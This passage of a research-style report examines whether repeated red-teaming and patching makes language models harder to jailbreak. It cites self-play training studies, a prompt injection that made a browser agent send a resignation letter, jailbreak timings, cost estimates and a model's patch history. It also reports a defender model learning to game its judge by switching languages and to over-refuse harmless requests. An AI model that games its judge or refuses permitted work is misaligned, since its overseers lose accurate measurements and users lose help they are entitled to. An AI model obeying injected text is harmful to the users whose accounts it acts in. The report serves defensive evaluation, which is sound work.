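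Individual methods varied widely around the average. PAIR, which revises its attack after each refusal, lost as much effectiveness in the second round as in the first, and its decline slowed only in the third. Translation into less common languages worked slightly better after three rounds than against the original model. Results for these methods are also a poor basis for predicting what an attacker that learns could do.

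The attacker in the loop gives a better idea of that. The researchers conclude from the falling quality of its successes that it could no longer both get past the defender and elicit the requested response. On the same scale as the table, its score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then to 0.22. The final score is almost twice the final mean for the five outside methods. On one of the two sets of requests, its score only fell from 0.311 to 0.306 between the second and third rounds. Against this attacker, the loop seems to be levelling off, but well above zero.

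The defender also became less useful. After the first round, its score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability marked out of 10, had fallen from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in subjects that need reasoning. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44% of the harmless XSTest requests that sound dangerous. The original model answered 84% to 92% of them in the other groups' tests. The defender answered only 8% of the harmless requests involving fiction and games.

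*CHASE* gives no such figures for the second and third rounds, so the later gains in safety may have come partly from the defender refusing more. A defender that drifted towards refusing everything would produce the same kind of falling curve.

The study's most useful evidence about the loop may be an experiment on how widely a patch protects. The researchers trained a second defender in the same way, but on saved PAIR attacks instead of their own attacker's. Its score against PAIR (lower is better) fell by about 80%, but its scores against TAP, AutoDAN and PAP fell by only 4% to 19%. One round of training on the learned attacks cut the scores against those three by about half or more, and the score against PAIR by only 24%. How widely a patch protects therefore depends heavily on the variety of attacks used in training, which is one of the conditions for a limit on the number of rounds.

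### Whether the attacker keeps its variety

A defender that learns can push an attacker to vary its methods. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, where the defender also learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

But training against a changing opponent isn't always enough. Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable when they trained attacker and defender at once. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft used a method called AdvGRPO, which trains the attacker alone first, so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start, and then updates the two in alternation. It also mixes in harmless requests and rewards helpful answers to them, so that the defender doesn't learn to refuse everything.

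The method produced strong attackers that also worked on models they had not trained against, and defenders with competitive safety scores. But GRPO tended to narrow the attacker's range of attacks during training, and two published remedies for this collapse didn't help. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the narrowing may leave the defender less robust to unfamiliar attacks. If so, the rewards on both sides could level off simply because the attacker has stopped exploring.

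The defender can also improve its score by exploiting the judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues give a reward of zero when the defender answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because switching languages could otherwise fool the judge. A reward curve doesn't show whether the defender has become safer or found a loophole like this.

### Testing the finished defender

None of the six studies tested its finished defender against an attacker newly trained to beat it, which is the central step in a test of convergence. The tests they did run vary in how close they come:

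- Bullwinkel and colleagues measure their defenders on standard sets of attacks.
- Liu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues add programs such as PAIR, which search for a new attack on each request but don't learn from one request to the next in the way a trained attacker does.
- Paulus and colleagues also use AdvGame's attacker, but it trained alongside the defender and may share its blind spots.
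- La Malfa and colleagues use attackers from a rival method, which had never met the defender and had no chance to adapt to it.
- In *CHASE*, each new attacker trains against the previous round's defender, so the first two defenders faced an attacker that had learned to beat them. It continued from the earlier attacker, however, and the third defender, with the score of 0.115, never faced one.

The most informative result is probably the 41% success rate of AdvGame's attacker against Self-RedTeam's defender, because that attacker had trained against a different model. An attacker trained against Self-RedTeam's defender might well have done better.

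The amount of computing required doesn't explain the omission. A Self-RedTeam run takes two to four hours on four high-end graphics processors (GPUs). Training ten new attackers with that much computing each, then doubling the amount three times, would take roughly 27 to 53 GPU-days. In Go, training the ninth adversary alone took 1,005 GPU-days, though on older GPUs.

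## Patch rounds on deployed models

The research teams stopped attacking their models once training ended. A company that has deployed a model has to keep testing and patching it, because outsiders attack each version as soon as it is released. Published results from these rounds show that some models now take far more effort to break than earlier ones did. But the improvement is uneven, and rising effort is weak evidence of how many vulnerabilities remain.

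### OpenAI's browser agent

The browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, so a successful prompt injection could make it send messages or move money from the user's accounts. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it searches for such attacks and released an update resulting from one of these searches.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. Before settling on an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. The model can then revise the draft and test it again, several times over. Some of its attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and it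 instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent, prioritizing attacks that the current version failed to resist, and strengthened the safeguards around it. When OpenAI sees outsiders use a new method, it can imitate it in the loop and patch against it in the same way.

OpenAI hopes to find attacks before outsiders do, and its attacking model has the advantage of seeing the agent's private reasoning. If OpenAI finds each hole ten times as fast as outsiders do, it will be first to about ten holes in every eleven. A bigger lead would shrink the outsiders' share but not eliminate it, and the lead may be much smaller for kinds of holes that the attacking model rarely looks for.

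OpenAI doesn't expect to finish red-teaming and patching. It compares prompt injection to online scams, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly. Success by that standard would be convergence in the sense that attacks become harder to carry out, even if vulnerabilities remain. The announcement gives no success rates from before and after the update, so it doesn't show how much harder or more costly attacks have become. OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, which limits what a successful attack can achieve.

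### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests, gives better figures on the effort needed to jailbreak a model. The institute, a government body, has found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it has tested. The jailbroken systems answered forbidden requests roughly as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would have.

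Jailbreaking has become much harder, at least for some models. When the institute tested one leading model on requests for help with biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak. For another leading model, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours.

The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of safeguards, including safety training, faster repair of universal jailbreaks, and real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers are separate models that try to flag harmful conversations. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says that his team at the institute found a number of attacks while working on the classifiers with Anthropic, and that the two sides fixed those attacks together.

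Several things besides patching could have produced the jump from ten minutes to seven hours. The institute's other comparisons, which Davies gives in round numbers, show differences nearly as large between models of the same age, and even within a single model:

| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Developer, among recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
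| Type of request, on one model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The institute doesn't say whether the same developer made both models in the first row. If not, some of the 40-fold increase may reflect a pre-existing difference between the companies.

The two tests also measured different kinds of work. In the first, the expert used a public vulnerability that someone else had spent the time finding, while in the second the expert had to devise a new jailbreak. Anyone who obtained that jailbreak could presumably have broken the second model in minutes too, until the developer patched it.

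The last row of the table shows that progress can be narrow. The model that took five hours to break on biology took about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Some monitors watch for only one type of misuse, and the institute adds that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier for developers to block. Even within a well-defended subject, models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

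### Longer attacks and the number of holes

After patching, an attack can take much longer to find even when most of the holes remain. Suppose a model has 12 easy holes that each take a tester two hours to find on average, and 100 rare ones that each take 700 hours. If the tester finds holes at random, the first takes about ten minutes on average. Once the developer has patched the 12 easy holes, the average rises to seven hours, about the same increase the institute recorded. But 100 of the original 112 holes are still open, and closing half of those would only double the average, to 14 hours.

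A model with a single remaining hole that takes seven hours to find would produce the same measurement. A developer could tell the two cases apart by patching whatever the testers find and timing them again. The next search would take about seven hours if many such holes remained and would never succeed if there had been only one. The institute has broken every system it has tested, which fits the case of many holes better, although each new model may also bring new holes.

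PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models* reports a finding by Daniel Zhu and colleagues that jailbroken frontier models keep most of their abilities. That agrees with the institute's finding about accuracy, so an attacker who puts in the seven hours can probably expect a useful answer. Rising effort might still protect people if complicated jailbreaks damaged the model's answers, as earlier research on the "jailbreak tax" had found.

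Investment in safety explains the longer times better than model capability does. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for less than 10% of the differences in resistance. A more capable model can be easier to attack if the model that monitors it has fallen behind. The times could therefore drop again if a company moved its safety staff to other work or released a new model without its best monitors.

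The testers' growing skill probably hides some of the progress. Davies says his team builds more sophisticated attacks every time defenders improve. If the testers had become twice as fast between the two tests, the seven-hour attack would have taken the earlier team 14 hours, and the recorded times would understate the improvement by half. Davies calls attack time a rough measure and thinks developers are still a long way from withstanding dedicated adversaries.

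### FAR.AI's price comparison

In July 2026, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI removed some of these difficulties by running the same attacks against four leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built the attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

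The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area. The researchers estimated how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak by random search. The figure for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

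| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were 2% and 46%. The expert mostly exploited the same weak areas as the random search, but more effectively. A developer that tested Gemini with a few dozen random combinations could easily have found nothing, while almost any informed attacker would have broken it.

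The $14,000 figure is a lower bound that depends on both how much testing FAR.AI did and how strong the models are. If the researchers had run twice as many attacks on the same models and still found nothing, the bound would have roughly doubled. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures suggest a success rate below 0.3%, though the evidence is somewhat weaker because many of the attacks share components.

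More importantly, FAR.AI used only attacks fixed in advance. It deliberately left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the target, the kind Nasr and colleagues used to break 12 published defences. The UK institute's experts build attacks for the specific model they are testing, which is probably much of the reason they have broken every system they tested while FAR.AI failed against two. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls its result "not a certificate of safety".

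The automated judges also missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified, and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. The misses can't have been that even, because ten biology jailbreaks did count as universal against an older model, Grok 4.3. However, some of the zeros may still leave out jailbreaks that worked.

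FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.3 allows a rare comparison with its successor, Grok 4.5. The newer model withstood every attack in biology, where developers have concentrated their efforts and where an expert had found ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and a random search found more in total.

The same comparison can't show whether the two strongest developers' newer models are harder to break, because neither those models nor their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had any universal jailbreaks in this test. Detecting a difference would require stronger attacks.

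The researchers rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact published versions. The rewritten jailbreaks still broke two of the four models many times. If the developers of those two models had blocked the published wording, their patches did little to stop the same ideas in different wording.

FAR.AI's announcement attributes the best results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. It also argues that every weakness in the test belongs to a known class that some developer already defends against. If so, the weaker companies could close most of the gap by copying the stronger ones. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and worked on the Go attacks, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about building effective defences against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

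Until the weaker companies catch up, patches to the best models give limited protection. An attacker who could use any of the four models would start with Grok, which costs $58 to break. Raising the cost of breaking Fable 5 from $14,000 to $28,000 would matter only to attackers who need an ability that the easier models lack.

### The jailbreak that outlived its model

A find-and-patch loop can also fail because nobody patches a known attack. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but a jailbreak posted on social media for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on every request.

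Using it took about 15 minutes of effort. The researchers also developed two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded on 99.6% of requests. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

This result doesn't show that patching failed, because Struppek and colleagues can't tell whether DeepSeek tried to fix the vulnerability. They know only that any attempt didn't work. A company that reruns every known attack before a release would have caught this one with little effort. The researchers attacked the model through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could still add a filter.

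DeepSeek can't do the same for copies that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft many of the harmful requests for its July comparison.

Downloadable models also limit how long a closed model's safeguards can matter. The UK institute cites outside estimates that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap holds, even perfect safeguards on a leading model would keep a dangerous ability out of most people's reach for less than a year. The institute still considers the delay worthwhile because governments and companies can use it to prepare.

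### One patch to Claude Fable 5

The best-documented recent patch followed a narrow bypass and involved taking a product off the market for 19 days. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 publicly. It gave a small group of trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

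The US government learned of the report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It then worked with the government and Amazon on a fix. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1.

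The patch was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model's answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards before and after the patch. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

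The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it measures how well Anthropic blocked that technique, not how many similar ones still work. The Go defenders also did very well against the adversaries they had trained against, but still lost to new ones. A more useful figure would be the success rate of people who knew about the new classifier and tried to bypass it.

FAR.AI tested Fable 5 next, in the week of July 13, and found no universal jailbreak in cyber or any other area. That is mildly reassuring about fixed attacks, but it provides little evidence about narrow bypasses like Amazon's, which FAR.AI's definition excluded. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, most of them minor, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant.

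Amazon's bypass may have been minor too. When Anthropic gave the task to weaker models, such as its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that the bypass was minor. But if that is right, the contest was far from zero-sum, because an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the bypass while Anthropic lost 19 days of sales.

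The government's concern extended beyond Anthropic. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the government's request, before its public launch on July 9, and compares the request to the earlier order about Fable 5. Testing before release becomes more valuable to a developer that faces this kind of intervention, because even a bypass that helps no one can be expensive once the product is on sale.

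### What the patch cost honest users

Because the new classifier is broad, it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 responds instead of Fable 5, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than none.

Anthropic had accepted such mistakes from the start. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. The margin makes small bypasses less serious, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only material inside the margin, which Anthropic would have liked to allow anyway. Anthropic thinks all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June were of this kind.

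A developer can therefore tolerate many small holes if they don't lead to anything dangerous. On this view, repeated red-teaming and patching could converge with holes remaining in the safety margin but none beyond it. Anthropic can't be sure it has reached that point, because it has to judge which requests are dangerous, and some that look harmless may help an attacker when combined.

The company has since relaxed some of its other filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms should run into the filter far less often. The cut could have come from a more accurate classifier, which needn't make attacks easier, or from a smaller margin, which leaves less room between a minor bypass and a dangerous one. The 85% figure alone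 isn't enough to tell whether the update reduced security.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

If most holes are harmless, a count of holes is a poor measure of progress. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores for four questions:

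- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker get hold of it?

Reviewers can raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first question is rated 0 without further scoring. Amazon's bypass would probably have been rated 0 under that rule, since weaker public models could do the same things.

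A scale like this would help a developer decide which holes to patch first, and it measures something closer to what attackers gain. It is less suited to tracking whether the loop is converging, because a rating can fall when nobody has patched anything. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have rated highly, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

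Suppose a developer leaves ten jailbreaks open for a year while freely available models become as capable as its own. All ten could drop to 0 on the scale. The developer's safeguards would be no better and the world no safer, since attackers could get the same help elsewhere. To measure its progress, the developer would have to rate old and new jailbreaks against the tools available on a single date.

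Agreement on severity could still speed up patching. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers dispute how serious a reported jailbreak is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act. Researchers may also not report jailbreaks because searching for harmful outputs violates the developers' terms of use. Unreported holes stay open longer, so more are open at any time, even if the developer patches quickly once it knows about them.

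Anthropic now invites researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5 and has promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a system that grades jailbreaks by capability gained, scope and ease of use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

### Tests of newer models

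Jailbreaks still work on the most recent models, though a single attempt usually fails. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% for chemical requests and 6.2% for biological requests. The chemical rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4%.

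If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of success after about 12 tries against Gemini's chemical safeguards and about 50 against Astra's. Real attempts aren't independent, so attackers might need more tries, or fewer if they learned from their failures. Astra's safeguards therefore take more effort to defeat, but the extra effort is fairly small for an attacker who can automate the attempts.

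These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's to show whether Gemini improved between versions 3.1 and 4. FAR.AI counted jailbreaks that worked on most requests in an area, while Gray Swan counts single attempts that succeed. Measuring a trend would require the same attacks, judges and definitions for both versions.

Gray Swan has tested 54 models on each of these two benchmarks, which makes such comparisons possible within its own results. It draws its attacks from public competitions but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them. A falling attack success rate is better evidence of general improvement on a private test than on a public one. But even a private test becomes outdated if attackers move to methods it doesn't include, and the rate would then keep falling while the real danger stayed the same.

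A newer index also checks whether a model achieves safety by refusing too much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) combines four public tests with one that tries common jailbreaking techniques. It gives credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a developer who raised the first score by blocking more of everything would lower the second. Because the index relies on common techniques, it shows whether developers have dealt with widely known attacks, a check DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have failed in May. It does not show what a determined attacker could still discover.
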